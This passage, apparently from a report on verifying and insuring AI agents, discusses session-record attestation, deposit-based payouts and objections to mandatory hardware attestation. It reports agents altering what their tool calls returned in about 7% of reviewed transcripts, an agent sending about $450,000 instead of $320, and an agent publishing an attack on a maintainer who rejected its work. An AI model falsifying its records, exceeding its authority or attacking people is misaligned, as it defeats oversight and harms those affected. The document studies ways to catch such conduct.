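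False alarms matter more when payments are automatic. With fuller records, the system flagged 22 of 298 clean runs, or 7.4%. In one of these runs, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the address was not on the structured list of permitted recipients. If 1% of 10,000 real sessions contained a violation, the system would, at these rates, flag about 80 of the 100 violating sessions and about 733 clean ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. Most customers would never file a claim over a clean session, but a dishonest customer could.

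The scheme is closer to a performance bond than to ordinary insurance, because the payout comes from the vendor's own deposit and no insurer spreads the risk across many vendors. In the researchers' example, the deposit is 1 ether (a cryptocurrency) and each payout is 0.1 ether, so an eleventh valid claim can't be paid until more money is deposited. The researchers have not worked out how large a deposit should be. A vendor could also provoke violations in its own sessions and claim the deposit back before real customers do.

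The design assumes that the vendor runs the recording software unmodified and connects it to every tool. Hardware attestation could support this assumption by showing that the vendor had loaded the approved recorder. Hua and colleagues leave attacks on the recorder to future work. Agents are another reason to protect the recorder. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

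The scheme handles only rules that a program can check from the record. Hua and colleagues looked at nine real incidents and found that suitable records and promises could have exposed several of them. In one, an agent that was asked for about $320 worth of a cryptocurrency sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000. A payment cap would have flagged the transfer. In another, an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The record could contain the article's text, but no fixed rule could decide whether it was defamatory.

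### The case against compulsory attestation

One objection is that attestation can expose trade secrets. An insurer that approves a policy file learns how the company controls its payments, and a fraudster who obtained the file would learn to keep payments below 10,000 euros. A model provider may have even more to protect. Supporters reply that outsiders usually need only hashes and a verdict, while an independent reviewer reads the confidential parts. Hua and colleagues, for example, keep the records off the public blockchain and show them only to the verifier. This addresses most leaks, but an insurer that sees only a verdict can't notice that the reviewer overlooked a gap in the rule.

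Attestation may also lead companies to focus on safety measures that hardware can check. In the pricing example, a company earns 12,000 euros a year for attesting its approval check and nothing for training managers to read invoices before they approve them, though the training might prevent more fraud. Jin and colleagues defend proof of guardrail on the grounds that it at least exposes false claims about safety measures, and that defence applies here too. Questionnaires also favour the measures they cover, and they are easier to falsify than attestations. An insurer can reduce the distortion by basing discounts on actual insurance claims and by keeping human audits for what hardware can't check.

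Dependence on approved hardware is harder to answer, and it is already disputed in the EU. The EU's age-verification project lets people prove they are old enough for a service without revealing their name or birth date. To stop people copying or sharing that proof, the project ties it to a key in the phone's protected hardware. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions to the plan. A maintainer had confirmed that hardware-bound attestation was mandatory, which worried users of Linux, of alternative versions of Android, and of apps they compile themselves.

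One critic urged the project to drop its plan to use Google's and Apple's checking services, arguing that this would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. GrapheneOS, which develops an alternative version of Android, argued that such checks will increasingly shut out competing hardware and operating systems. Another writer made a similar complaint about the internet company Cloudflare's "signed agents" programme, objecting that an application form is not a standard.

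Supporters of the checks point out that without a protected key, one adult could give copies of a proof of age to any number of children. Simon Støvring, an app developer whom Tsai also quotes, welcomed Apple's app attestation on the Mac because it would help him protect the online services behind his app.

The precedent only partly applies to agents. A company can buy or rent another server more easily than a citizen can replace a phone, and the age-verification project has to serve almost everyone. But a small company that compiles its own open-source runtime would have a similar problem, because no publisher supplies a reference value for its version. If attestation were compulsory, the company would have to pay a reviewer, switch to a commercial product or stop using the agent.

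A rule could reduce lock-in by specifying the protection required instead of naming products. Germany's plans for its digital identity wallet, in a passage that Tsai quotes, require keys to resist attackers of a certain strength and refer to an international standard for measuring that strength. For agents, a regulator or insurer could also accept an independent audit in place of hardware evidence, at a price that reflects the difference in risk. The 25 well-run companies in the pricing example could then avoid paying 70,000 euros.

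The case for requiring attestation by law is weakest where a company runs the agent on its own premises. The company would have to buy hardware to protect against its own staff, even though Intel and AMD don't promise that their chips will resist people who can open the server.
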